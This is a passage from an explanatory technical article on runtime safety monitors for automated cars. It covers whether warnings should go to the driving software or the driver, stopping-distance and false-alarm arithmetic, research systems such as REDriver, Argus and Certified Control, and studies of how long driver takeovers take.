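The outcome depends on how hard the software brakes and how long the driver takes to respond. A plausible figure for the braking is 4 m/s², which a May 2026 amendment to the draft global rules sets in an entry on falling back to a mitigated risk condition, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). That is firm braking, though a car on a dry road can brake much harder.

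Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who works on the regulation of automated driving, has estimated how long a Level 3 car must keep driving after it warns the driver. In a Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE, he put it at "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". This is an expert's estimate, not a measurement, but it's good enough for a rough calculation.

| Time after the warning | Software brakes at once at 4 m/s² | Driver gets a request and the car keeps its speed |
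|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 52 m travelled, 79 km/h | 60 m travelled, 108 km/h |
| 4 s | 88 m travelled, 50 km/h | 120 m travelled, collision at 108 km/h |
| 6 s | 108 m travelled, 22 km/h | The driver would only now be taking control |
| 7.5 s | 112.5 m travelled, stopped | |

The software stops the car with 7.5 metres to spare, but a delay of a quarter of a second before braking would use up that margin. The human driver cannot stop the car in time.

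A general formula makes it easy to try other speeds and lead times. Let v be the speed, T the lead time, a the deceleration and d the delay before braking starts. The car covers vd metres during the delay and v²/2a metres while braking, and it has vT metres in which to do both. It therefore stops in time if

v ≤ 2a(T − d)

With a = 4 m/s², T = 4 seconds and no delay, the limit is 32 metres a second, or about 115 km/h. Regulation 157 now permits 130 km/h, which is above that limit, so at top speed the car would have to brake harder even if the response were instant. With a delay of six seconds, the right-hand side is negative, so the driver could not stop in time at any speed. For that driver to stop from 108 km/h at the same braking rate, the monitor would have to warn 9.75 seconds ahead.

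Monitors might be able to predict trouble somewhat more than four seconds ahead. SelfOracle's performance declined only slightly when Stocco and colleagues asked it to predict misbehaviours up to about six seconds in advance. They advise caution about this result because the bad weather on their tracks built up smoothly and may have given unusually early signs of trouble. At the 30 mph limit in their tests, a car travels only 54 metres in four seconds. The software could wait more than two seconds before braking at 4 m/s² and still stop within that distance.

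A driver who is already watching the road can respond to a warning much sooner than one who is reading. If a Level 2 driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the warning and brakes at 8 m/s² (both numbers are invented), the car stops after about 101 metres. The warning that came too late for the driver who was reading would come in time for this one, at the same speed and with the same monitor.

These calculations assume a fixed hazard on a dry road. A car drifting out of its lane has no fixed point to stop before, though slowing down would still give it more time and make a crash less severe. Snow can lengthen the stopping distance, because tyres may not manage a deceleration of even 4 m/s² on it, and it is also the sort of weather that triggers warnings from a monitor trained in sunshine.

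### Who knows enough to respond

A fast response can still be wrong, because SelfOracle's score doesn't show where a danger is or confirm that there is one. Software could reasonably slow the car in response to a high score, since a lower speed helps in most kinds of trouble, but the score would give it no reason to steer left rather than right.

It would also be pointless to send the warning to the steering network itself, as SelfOracle's rule for Level 5 might suggest, because the network would receive the same unfamiliar image and produce the same steering angle. The warning has to reach another part of the software that can slow or stop the car without depending on whatever is failing.

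Drivers can know much more than the software or much less. A driver who has watched fog thicken for ten minutes will understand at once why a warning has sounded, but one who has just looked up from a phone has to work it out and may see nothing wrong. In the ThirdEye case where the car went straight on at a bend, a driver who looked up two seconds earlier would have seen a clear road and the car still in its lane, and might well have done nothing.

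### Whether the driver is available

The driver's availability changes from minute to minute, so the designer can't settle it in advance and the car has to check it when the warning comes. This is one use for the readiness monitoring that the Chinese standard requires and the UN rules also expect of features that need a fallback user. If the camera shows that the driver is asleep, a takeover request only uses up lead time, so the car should start slowing immediately.

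Level 3 driving places conflicting demands on the driver that a camera cannot resolve. iChongqing, a Chinese news site, explains that China's Level 3 rules let users take their eyes off the road within limits, but require them to resume driving immediately when asked. A driver in the middle of an email may be allowed to look away, but will probably fail to take over immediately. Sources also disagree about whether drivers may take their hands off the wheel. iChongqing reports that Level 3 permits this within limits, while S&P Global writes that mainland China prohibits it.

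The readiness check is a second monitor, with its own false alarms and misses. The May 2026 amendment to the global rules refers to gaze directed at the area relevant to driving. A camera can measure gaze fairly easily, but a person can look at the road while thinking about something else.

### The cost of responding to nothing

Most warnings may well be false, so the price of a needless response can outweigh the benefit of a correct one. Let q be the monitor's precision, G the harm that a response avoids when the warning is correct, and C the harm or nuisance it causes when the warning is false. Responding is worthwhile on average if

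qG > (1 − q)C

or, after rearranging, if G/C is greater than (1 − q)/q.

In simulation, about 28% of SelfOracle's warnings were correct. At that precision, responding to a warning is worthwhile if a needed response prevents more than 2.5 times as much harm as a needless one causes. If failures are rare enough for precision to fall to 2.7%, as in one of the worked examples above, the harm prevented has to be more than 36 times the harm caused. If only one warning in 3,600 is correct, it has to be about 3,600 times.

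The response to a warning should be milder when the monitor is less reliable. Preventing a serious crash is surely worth 36 brief, gentle slowdowns, but it is much less clear that it is worth 3,600 unplanned stops on a motorway, each of which could cause a crash behind the car. Stocco and colleagues' description of false alarms as causing discomfort "even if not dangerous" is fair for a chime but not for a sudden stop at 108 km/h.

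The same formula shows why time comes before cost in the list. If the driver can't act within the lead time, G is close to zero for a takeover request, so the request isn't worth sending however precise the monitor is. In the four-second example, asking the reader to take over would achieve nothing even if the monitor were always right. A false request would still interrupt them, and it could teach them to ignore later ones.

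### Software first, driver first or both at once

The main argument for sending the warning to the software first is speed. Software can begin to brake almost immediately, it doesn't fall asleep, and from Level 3 up the car needs an automatic stop anyway. Smith goes further and argues that, from a regulator's point of view, it makes more sense to offer Level 4 in a wide enough range of conditions to be useful than to design a car that has to hand control back to the driver.

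If the software received the warnings, it would act on every false alarm. At SelfOracle's stricter setting, it would slow or stop the car about once every 25 minutes in familiar, sunny conditions, and more often in bad weather. A driver watching the road could dismiss many of those alarms at a glance. A backup controller that uses the same camera as the main system might fail at the same time and for the same reason.

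Sending the warning to the driver first makes sense when there is plenty of time or when the driver is already supervising. At Level 2 the driver is responsible for supervising and can often see what the warning is about, and a false alarm does little more than make them look at the road. A Level 3 car can also reasonably warn the driver first when it detects that its motorway section ends in two minutes. Warning the driver first does not work in a sudden failure, for the reasons given in the four-second example. Reuters reports that some car executives and industry experts consider passing control between car and driver unworkable or unsafe in general, which would be an argument against takeover requests even when there is more time.

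One compromise is for the software to start slowing the car while the driver receives the request. Gentle slowing gains very little time. At 2 m/s², the car in the example reaches the obstacle after 4.75 seconds instead of 4, so a driver who is reading still can't respond in time. Slowing is still worthwhile because it reduces the collision speed from 108 to 74 km/h, which removes more than half of the energy.

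A combined response can also leave it unclear who is driving. The driver may grab the wheel and swerve while the software is braking, or may see the car slowing and assume the software has everything under control. According to AUTOCRYPT, the reason to check that the user is ready before a handover is to prevent such "mode confusion." Because the software and the driver both respond to every warning, a false alarm slows the car and interrupts the driver.

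On balance, at Level 3 the software should receive the warning first whenever the lead time is shorter than the driver is likely to need, which is under about ten seconds at motorway speed on the figures above. The car should notify the driver at the same time, but ask them to take over only once it is slow and stable. Takeover requests that come before any automated response are better kept for limits the car can foresee, such as the end of a permitted road. At Level 2 the warning should go to the driver, with automatic braking for cases where the driver would react too late. From Level 4 up it should go to the software, and passengers need only an explanation. These recommendations follow from arithmetic and the division of duties, and a test comparing the warning routes with real drivers could still overturn them, especially the ten-second figure.

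### Carmakers and Level 3 in 2025 and 2026

Several carmakers have recently decided that Level 3 systems, which can hand control back to the driver, aren't worth selling for now. Stellantis shelved its AutoDrive programme in 2025 because of high cost, the complexity of validating the system and limited consumer interest, according to S&P Global. BMW is dropping its Personal Pilot system from the updated 7 Series in 2026, and its research chief, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was not yet strong enough to make Level 3 profitable. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS this year, but a Mercedes spokesperson told Reuters that the company plans to release an improved Level 3 system in a few years.

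The early systems cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000. Until recently they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. S&P Global adds that they regularly deactivated, which customers disliked. Each request to take over, even a correct one, makes the system less useful to a driver who paid to look away from the road.

Level 3 systems are also expensive to develop. A McKinsey survey that Reuters cites put the cost of one for motorways at up to $1.5 billion, roughly double that of a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo who is now on the board of the carmaker Rivian, said that companies and customers were finding that the benefits weren't worth the effort.

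Liability is another reason, though the sources disagree about how settled it is. S&P Global states that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above. Reuters reports only that analysts expect the risk to manufacturers to rise, and cites a law journal article saying it remains unclear how liability is divided between driver and carmaker. That uncertainty could deter a manufacturer almost as much as certain liability would.

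The companies retreating from Level 3 have mostly turned to "Level 2+", the industry's name for advanced Level 2 systems. S&P Global forecasts much faster growth for these than for Level 3 between 2026 and 2030. In a Level 2+ car, the driver again has the duty to watch the road, so a runtime monitor's warning goes to somebody who should already be looking. The driver may not be looking, however, because the car may be doing nearly all of the driving.

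Other manufacturers are still going ahead. Ford plans to offer an eyes-off system on affordable electric models from 2028, and Doug Field, who runs its electric-vehicle business, told Reuters that it would save drivers time. General Motors and Honda have also announced Level 3 plans. China's government approved its first Level 3 car in December 2025. Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, predicts in 蔺's report that Level 3 will come into large-scale use there between the second half of 2026 and 2027.

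## Sending the warning to the driving software

The driving software can respond to a warning in many ways, from easing off the accelerator to stopping at the roadside. Stronger responses generally need more specific warnings.

| Response | What the warning must carry | How normal driving resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down and leave wider gaps | Only that something may be wrong | The score stays low for a set time |
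| Plan a more cautious path | How uncertain the software is about each possible path | Automatically, as uncertainty falls |
| Correct or reject a command | Which planned action breaks which rule, and when | With the next plan that passes the check |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Whether that controller can still keep the car safe | After the main software's plans have passed for a set time |
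| Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre | That driving can't continue, which parts still work and where the car can stop | After a check that the cause has gone |

An unfamiliarity score alone, like SelfOracle's, is enough to trigger the first response. It could also trigger a crude version of the last one, stopping the car in its lane. It isn't enough for the responses in between, because those require knowing what is wrong with a particular plan.

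### Slowing down and checking again

A car that has slowed down after a warning should speed up again only once the warning score has stayed below a second, lower threshold for several seconds. If the car used the same threshold for slowing down and speeding up, a score hovering around it would make the car brake and accelerate repeatedly.

The software can also look for more evidence before it does anything drastic. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (Duracz, Chandy and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor with several thresholds, which can trigger a warning, a request for more data or a correction. Its example is a drone that must stay out of no-fly zones. The drone estimates its position from its own acceleration and from photographs of the ground, and it can switch on GPS, which uses more power. If confidence that the drone will stay clear is too low, the monitor first uses extra power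 to get better data. It calls for a change of course only if confidence is still too low and the drone has no power to spare.

A car could compare a suspicious camera image with radar before braking, as long as the comparison takes much less time than the warning's lead time. Duracz and colleagues warn that false alarms can cause needless corrections, or even make a stable system unstable.

### Letting uncertainty change the plan

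Driving software can also become more cautious without waiting for an alarm. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) proposes robust imitative planning, which uses a deep ensemble to choose the path. Each network k in the ensemble learns from recordings of expert drivers to estimate q_k(y | x), the likelihood that an expert would drive path y in scene x.

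The most cautious version chooses

y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x)

The software gives each path the lowest score it gets from any network, then chooses the path with the highest of these scores. The full method also rewards paths that end near the destination. The effect shows in these invented scores, where closer to zero is better.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
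| Path A | −1 | −9 | −8 | −9 |
| Path B | −8 | −1 | −9 | −9 |
| Path C | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 |

A car with only network 1 would take path A, and a car with only network 2 would take path B, but the other networks give each of these paths a very bad score. The cautious planner takes path C, which no network rates as dangerous. A less cautious version averages the networks' scores, and it would also choose C here.

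Filos and colleagues tested the method on recordings of real driving in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, a single network's predicted path was on average 3.64 metres from the human driver's, and the cautious version reduced this to 3.29 metres, an improvement of about 10%. No car followed the predicted paths. The researchers also built a simulated benchmark of unfamiliar scenes and report that their methods beat all the alternatives they tried on it. They claim only that the method can recover from "some" unfamiliar conditions.

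This approach has no separate alarm, so it cannot raise a false one. Needless uncertainty instead makes the planner choose an overcautious path, and the next plan can be normal again. The weakness is that all the networks learn from the same recordings, so they could agree on the same bad path, and the planner would then have no reason for caution.

### Correcting and rejecting commands

A monitor can check the plan itself before the car carries it out. An earlier example is Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, who added such a check to Baidu's Apollo, between the stage that plans a path and the stage that turns it into steering and braking. Users write traffic rules as logical formulas, and REDriver calculates how close the plan comes to breaking them. With a speed limit of 90 km/h and a planned top speed of 85, for instance, the margin is 5. If the margin falls below a threshold,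 REDriver repairs the plan as follows:

1. It finds the earliest moment in the plan when the margin is too small.
2. It calculates how much a small change in each quantity, such as speed or position, would affect the margin at that moment.
3. It changes the quantity with the greatest effect that the car can control, and it halves the change if the repair turns out to make things worse.
4. It passes the repaired plan on.

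In one example, the plan puts the car only about 8 metres from a stop line after six seconds, with the light about to turn red. REDriver moves that position back by 7.7 metres and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. Apollo keeps producing new plans, so the correction disappears once it is no longer needed.

Sun and colleagues tested this in a simulator at junctions where Apollo was known to break Chinese traffic law. They ran each setting 100 times. The table gives the number of runs that obeyed the law and, in brackets, the share of plans that REDriver changed.

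| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, threshold 0.9 | REDriver, threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 (7%) | 80 (17%) |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 (4%) | 35 (43%) |
| T-junction | 45 | 42 (8%) | 43 (52%) |

False alarms cause the drop between the last two columns. Many good plans have a margin of exactly 1, so a threshold of 1.0 makes REDriver repair plans that have nothing wrong with them. At the single-direction junction, this small change in the threshold undid most of the benefit. At the T-junction, REDriver made little difference at any threshold (its best result was 55), partly because Apollo's emergency stop command overrides the repaired plan in heavy traffic.

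Not all of these corrections made the car more careful. At two of the junctions, Apollo sometimes broke the law by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver made it go. That is fine if the road is clear, but the car judges that from its sensor data, which Sun and colleagues assume is accurate.

The software can also reject a command. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) covers commands that are safe at the moment but would make the journey fail, for example by skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or using up the remaining fuel. Its monitor predicts several steps ahead. If any predicted step is unsafe or makes the journey impossible to complete, a fallback controller replaces the command with one that keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

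Researchers deliberately introduced faulty commands into 108 simulated journeys. The share completed successfully was 44% without a monitor and 73% with one. It stayed at 44% with a monitor that checked only immediate driving safety, because the faulty commands weren't immediately dangerous.

In all 30 failed journeys that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had been activated but couldn't prevent the failure. Twenty-four involved a driving safety failure, and 21 took place in dense traffic. Detection was absent or late in only nine. A better monitor would have changed little in most of these journeys, because the car needed a better response than slowing down in its lane.

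The monitor also rejected 8% of workable commands on journeys without introduced faults when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six steps and, oddly, only 2% at eight. The success rates in this test are all multiples of one sixth, so the test may have included very few journeys, and these differences could easily be chance.

### Runtime assurance, step by step

Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance. A capable but unproven controller drives, a monitor checks it continuously, and a simpler, more trustworthy controller takes over when necessary. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, explained in *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021). Designers define a set of safe states and, within it, a smaller set from which the simple controller can always keep the system safe. Control switches at the edge of the smaller set, because at the edge of the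 larger one it may be too late to keep the system safe. Similarly, the Boeing 777 runs a complex main controller alongside a secondary one based on the older 747.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, built a version for cars in which a single network plans the path directly from sensor data. It works like this:

1. The driving software proposes a path and a speed.
2. A monitor predicts where the car and everything around it will be over the next three seconds. It draws a box around each road user and enlarges the boxes as it looks further ahead, since the predictions become less certain.
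3. The monitor looks for three hazards: a collision, driving through a stop sign or red light, and being stuck somewhere dangerous. To reduce false alarms, it ignores a predicted collision that is moving further into the future.
4. It records a 1 for each frame with a hazard and a 0 for each frame without. For collisions and stop signals, the recommended setting is a threshold of four within the last five frames, so one strange frame can't trigger a takeover. Being stuck has to last for a whole series of frames.
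5. When the threshold is reached, a backup controller takes over. It plans a route around fixed obstacles and sets the speed with a standard formula for following another vehicle. A red light counts as a stationary vehicle ahead.
6. The main software keeps proposing paths while the backup controller drives. It gets control back after 20 consecutive frames without a hazard, which is one second of simulated time.

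In the last step, the main software must show that it has recovered before it regains control. This is safer than returning control as soon as the car has avoided the immediate danger.

Wang and colleagues tested Argus with three driving systems on 220 short simulated routes. With Argus, the share of routes completed without a violation rose from 14–17% to 33–40%. They report that Argus prevented 64.38% of violations, which is the unweighted average of the reductions in three kinds of violation on each of two sets of routes. On the short routes, collisions fell by 51%, to between four and five per kilometre. On the second set, 20 much longer routes, no car completed any route without a violation, with or without Argus.

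Argus took over before 94% of violations, and 64% of its takeovers were necessary, meaning they came no more than three seconds before a violation. The other 36% were needless, but the cars still drove better overall. This suggests that software can tolerate quite a few false alarms if the response is reversible and the car keeps moving.

This tolerance had a limit. When a single alarming frame was enough to trigger a takeover, precision fell to 30%, and one of the systems completed 30% of routes instead of 60%. That comparison used only ten routes, so the difference is three routes, but it is in the same direction as the REDriver results.

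The rescues also might not work as well on a real road. The speed formula assumes a comfortable braking rate of 20 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can usually manage. The monitor also needed about 0.37 seconds per frame on the researchers' computers, mostly to turn camera images into a map of the surroundings. A simulator can pause for this calculation, but a real car at 108 km/h would travel about 44 metres in the almost 1.5 seconds needed to collect four alarming frames.

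### When the backup controller uses the same faulty picture

Simplex was designed for systems in which the controller is the part most likely to fail. But Jackson and colleagues point out that in a self-driving car, perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. If the perception network fails to detect a pedestrian, both controllers receive data showing an empty road, so switching between them does not help.

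Argus has this weakness in part. It uses its own perception network, but that network still depends on camera images. Argus has a formal safety guarantee, but one of its conditions is accurate perception. When tested with perfect information from the simulator, Argus eliminated stop-signal violations, but the cars still had about four collisions per kilometre on the short routes. Better perception would help, but the backup controller has other problems too.

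An obvious remedy is to give the monitor a different sensor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated this in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A neural network drove the car, and a separate monitor used conventional software and LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, to detect obstacles and apply the brakes. They tested five successive versions of the driving network on 2,400 scenarios each.

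The monitor prevented many crashes with every version, but it became less effective as the driving improved. The following figures compare the second version with the fifth, which had the most training.

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without the monitor, normal traffic | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor, normal traffic | 0.120 | 0.125 |
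| Crashes per km with the monitor, twice as many vehicles | 0.173 | 0.204 |

With the monitor in place, the better driving network made the car slightly more dangerous in normal traffic and caused 18% more crashes when there were twice as many vehicles. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so more of the remaining crashes were ones it could not prevent. A monitor's precision also tends to fall as the driving software improves, so an update can make the monitor worse in both ways.

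Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must test the car and monitor together after every update to the driving network. They stress that their simulated car was unrealistically unsafe and that the experiment shows only that the effect can happen, not how common it is. Even so, the result shows that developers can't measure a monitor once and assume it will keep catching the same share of failures.

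### Certified Control's argument and proposed answer

A monitor with its own sensor still needs software to interpret the data. Jackson and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict between three things a monitor should be:

- **Verifiable:** small and simple enough for engineers to prove that it works.
- **Tolerant:** it intervenes only when necessary.
- **Sensitive:** it prevents accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions.

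A monitor can be any two of simple, sensitive and tolerant, but not all three. One that never lets the car move is simple and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is simple and tolerant. A monitor that is both sensitive and tolerant has to distinguish real hazards from harmless things, and the sophisticated perception this takes makes it too complex to verify.

Snow can cause false warnings because LiDAR pulses bounce off snowflakes. Suppose a simple monitor brakes when 10% of the laser points come from something close. It will miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the view. If the designer makes the monitor much more sensitive, falling snow will stop the car on an empty road. Software that filters out the snow would solve both problems, but then someone has to prove that the filter never removes a real obstacle.

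The proposed solution is to have the main software supply the evidence, since checking evidence is much easier than finding it. The main software does the difficult filtering, then gives the monitor a "certificate" containing its planned action and a selection of the original laser points. The sensor digitally signs the points, so the main software can't invent any.

For driving straight ahead, the monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points span the whole width and height of the lane ahead, and that there are no large gaps between them. If a laser pulse travels past the stopping distance before hitting something, its path up to that distance is clear. Any obstacle within that distance that is larger than the permitted gaps would block at least one pulse.

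The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller that prepares the certificate, including libraries. Jackson and colleagues proved the monitor's code correct by hand. They also tested it on a one-tenth-scale model racing car, using confetti as snow. The monitor accepted certificates that left out the confetti. In another test, the researchers made the controller wrongly filter out a thin plastic cable that represented a fallen branch. The missing points left a gap, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

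This convincingly answers the fairly narrow question of whether anything solid is in the way. The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it could miss something tall but very thin. It would also reject every certificate in a total white-out. Sometimes it would stop the car on a clear road because a bug kept the main software from producing a good certificate, so avoiding needless stops still depends partly on the complex software that the design was supposed to avoid trusting.

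The approach also requires software that can justify its actions with specific evidence. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is a problem for a single network that turns camera images into steering commands, the kind of system SelfOracle and Argus monitor.

### Needless braking and stops

False alarms can do harm even when they go to software, which doesn't get annoyed or stop paying attention. In the REDriver and Argus results, both cars drove worse when their monitors intervened too readily. The people in the car behind also have to respond whenever the car brakes needlessly.

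A simple calculation shows how much the strength of the response matters. Suppose the driver behind copies the car's braking exactly, but d seconds late. If the car loses Δv of its speed, the gap between them shrinks by

Δv × d

Suppose a false alarm makes a self-driving car brake at 108 km/h (30 metres a second). The driver behind is following at a distance of one second, or 30 metres, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the car slows briefly to 25 metres a second, the gap shrinks by 7.5 metres, which is uncomfortable but safe. If the car stops completely, the gap would need to be 45 metres, so the driver behind hits it unless they brake harder than it did.

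Terrosi and colleagues note that some automated vehicles have often been hit from behind after braking hard in road tests. Their experiment couldn't measure this danger because they switched on the monitor's brakes only in the last two seconds before a crash that was already going to happen. At ten frames a second, the monitor's false-alarm rate of 0.4% to 1% means 144 to 360 false-alarm frames an hour, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable.

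Drivers call sudden braking for no apparent reason "phantom braking". In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints about it in nine months. A few months earlier, Tesla had recalled 11,704 cars because a software fault could cause false collision warnings or trigger the automatic emergency brakes. These cases show that needless automatic braking can be serious enough for a regulator to treat it as a safety defect, although complaints aren't confirmed faults and neither case involved an unfamiliarity monitor like SelfOracle. Wang and colleagues also cite an AI incident database entry about a Tesla, allegedly in self-driving mode, that braked suddenly and caused a pile-up in a tunnel.

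Hard braking therefore needs much stronger evidence than a gentle slowdown does. That evidence could be a predicted collision that persists over several frames or that a second sensor confirms. An unfamiliarity score alone seems a poor reason to brake hard.

### Stopping the car and asking for remote help

A minimal risk manoeuvre is the last resort for software that can't continue safely, and the rules already require one when a Level 3 driver fails to take over. The software needs to know where there is room to stop and which sensors, brakes and steering functions still work, because a car whose side camera isn't working shouldn't try to cross two lanes to reach the shoulder. Once stopped, the car shouldn't set off again just because the warning score has fallen, since the view from a stationary car may look familiar.

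In a car without a driver, a remote assistant can help at this point. In SAE International's example, the assistant helps with an empty bag that a LiDAR monitor couldn't distinguish from a rock. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a similar arrangement in 2024, in which its cars can request information from remote staff about a confusing scene, such as which lanes are closed at roadworks. The car's own software stays in control and decides how to use the answer.

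Remote help is too slow for an emergency. The video has to reach the assistant, who must understand the scene and reply, and the connection may fail. In the earlier example with four seconds of warning, the car would hit the obstacle unless the reply arrived in time for it to brake. The car therefore has to slow down or stop on its own and ask for help afterwards.

Filos and colleagues suggest something similar for robust imitative planning. When the networks disagree too much for the software to choose a safe path, it requests guidance from an expert driver and learns from the response. That could work well for a car waiting at confusing roadworks, but a car already sliding towards them has no time to wait for guidance.

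Remote assistants can also make false alarms less disruptive. If a car stops unnecessarily, an assistant may be able to get it moving again within about a minute, so it blocks the road for less time. This works less well when many cars need help at once. Fog could trigger the monitors of every car in a fleet within a few minutes, leaving most of them stopped in poor visibility while they wait for an assistant.

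## Sending the warning to the driver

Unlike a remote assistant, a person in the driver's seat sees the road directly, without a video link that might fail, and can reach the controls. But someone who has been reading or playing a game has to go through several steps to resume driving.

### From the signal to a steady car

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
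| Notice | Hears, feels or sees the signal | Very little, since nothing visible happens |
| Look up | Moves their eyes to the road | The first glance at the road |
| Reach the controls | Puts hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | The first touch, or the press of a button |
| Understand | Works out what is wrong and where other vehicles are | Mirror checks, and answers to questions afterwards |
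| Choose | Decides whether to brake, steer or carry on | How the choice compares with the alternatives |
| Act | Makes the first deliberate movement | What many studies call the takeover time |
| Stabilise | Gets past the hazard and settles the speed and lane | The time until the hazard is behind the car |

The steps can overlap or come in the wrong order, as when a startled driver brakes before looking up. They also depend on different factors. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) timed three of the steps separately in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology: pressing a button that switched the car to manual control, looking at the road, and making the first conscious movement of the wheel or pedals.

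The researchers predicted each response time from the driver's age, experience and driving style, then added other information to see what improved the predictions. Adding the driver's awareness of the road, judged from eye movements and a questionnaire, cut the error by 9% to 10% for the button press and the first glance. For the first conscious movement, it cut the error by only about 6%, while adding spare capacity, meaning how capable drivers felt compared with how demanding they found the task, cut it by about 12%.

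So a driver can look up quickly and still be slow to work out what to do. Drivers' ratings of their spare capacity may be biased, though, because they gave them after each takeover, and someone who had just struggled would naturally call the task demanding.

### Why touching the wheel is not enough

Every system needs an action that hands control to the driver, and engineers tend to choose one that is easy to detect. The Delft simulator used a button. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the brake pedal in their simulator, and one press gave the driver control of both steering and speed. In *Real-World Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Driving System Technology*, Morales-Alvarez, Marouf and colleagues (2021) put people in a real Toyota on a test track, where placing their hands on the steering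 wheel switched off the automation.

A driver can do any of these things without understanding the scene, and can also get the actions themselves wrong. If a car hands over control at a touch, the driver could switch off the automation by accident. At Delft, the researchers discarded 16 of 513 takeovers because the driver either took control before the request or forgot to press the button, without which turning the wheel had no effect.

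Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of 364 drivers taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. They analysed 6,206 of these, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off.

For those cases, they calculated the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of the cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than in the five seconds before. Wang and Zhou estimate that the typical conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve and that about a quarter lasted longer than five seconds.

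This doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse, because braking takes time to work. Let s be the gap, c the closing speed and b the amount by which the car is braking harder than the vehicle ahead. The time to collision starts to rise only when

b > c²/s

In an invented example, a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres a second when its driver starts braking at 2 m/s². The car ahead keeps its speed. The time to collision starts at 3 seconds and would rise immediately only if the driver braked harder than 3.3 m/s². At 2 m/s², it falls to about 2.2 seconds and begins to rise after 2.8 seconds of braking. The gap stops shrinking at 5 metres. If the driver had braked at 1.5 m/s² instead, the cars would have collided, even though the two takeovers look the same when the driver first touches the pedal.

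### How long takeovers take

The main meta-analysis of takeover times, by Zhang, De Winter and colleagues (2019), covers 129 studies. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) report in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* that its times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across 520 takeovers, with a long tail of slow ones. That would be only about four takeovers per study, so the 520 values are probably group averages, in which case individual drivers would vary even more.

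Other collections give quite different ranges. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, in which drivers took between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Wang and Zhou cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) in which drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues report that several other studies mostly found times between 2 and 3.5 seconds. They also report that earlier tests in real traffic found times below one second, in which a driver could plausibly touch the wheel but could hardly understand what is happening on the road.

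Some of the slow takeover times don't show how fast the driver could have been, because people who have plenty of time tend to use it. Research that Liang and colleagues cite found that moderate time pressure made takeovers faster and better. But drivers can also respond quickly by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and may surprise the driver behind.

Several things affect the time or the quality of a takeover:

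- **The other activity.** Mentally demanding tasks slow drivers down. Reading has a worse effect than listening because it keeps their eyes off the road, whereas one study found that a spoken task made no difference to takeover time.
- **Traffic and the road.** Other vehicles lengthen takeovers and make them rougher, and bends can lengthen them too.
- **The signal.** Drivers respond better to sound or vibration than to a display alone.
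- **Fatigue.** With a five-second budget, tired drivers braked harder and chose worse paths than alert ones.

In a test-track experiment by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, 14 participants rode at 30 and 50 km/h while naming the colours of printed words, writing text backwards on a phone, or feeling for three screws in a bag of chocolate balls. The takeover request came after 30 seconds. Reaction times differed clearly between the activities at both speeds, and speed also affected them. Because the track was straight and empty and a supervisor sat beside the driver, the experiment covers the early steps of a takeover much better than the later ones.

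### A seven-second budget at Delft

A time budget is the time between a takeover request and the hazard. Many experiments use seven seconds, and Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten. Liang, Calvert and van Lint asked whether one fixed budget suits every driver.

In their simulator, 57 people rode along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h while doing a memory task with a moving blue box. Seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before the car would hit a crash ahead, three beeps and a message on the windscreen prompted them to take over. They had to change lanes, pass the crash and return to their original lane. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three versions of the memory task. The other Delft paper describes the same set-up and number of drivers, so the two very likely report the same experiment and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

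Nobody crashed. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision, and they felt less satisfied and more at risk. The harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision but had no clear effect on how sharply they braked or steered.

The researchers then split the budget into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

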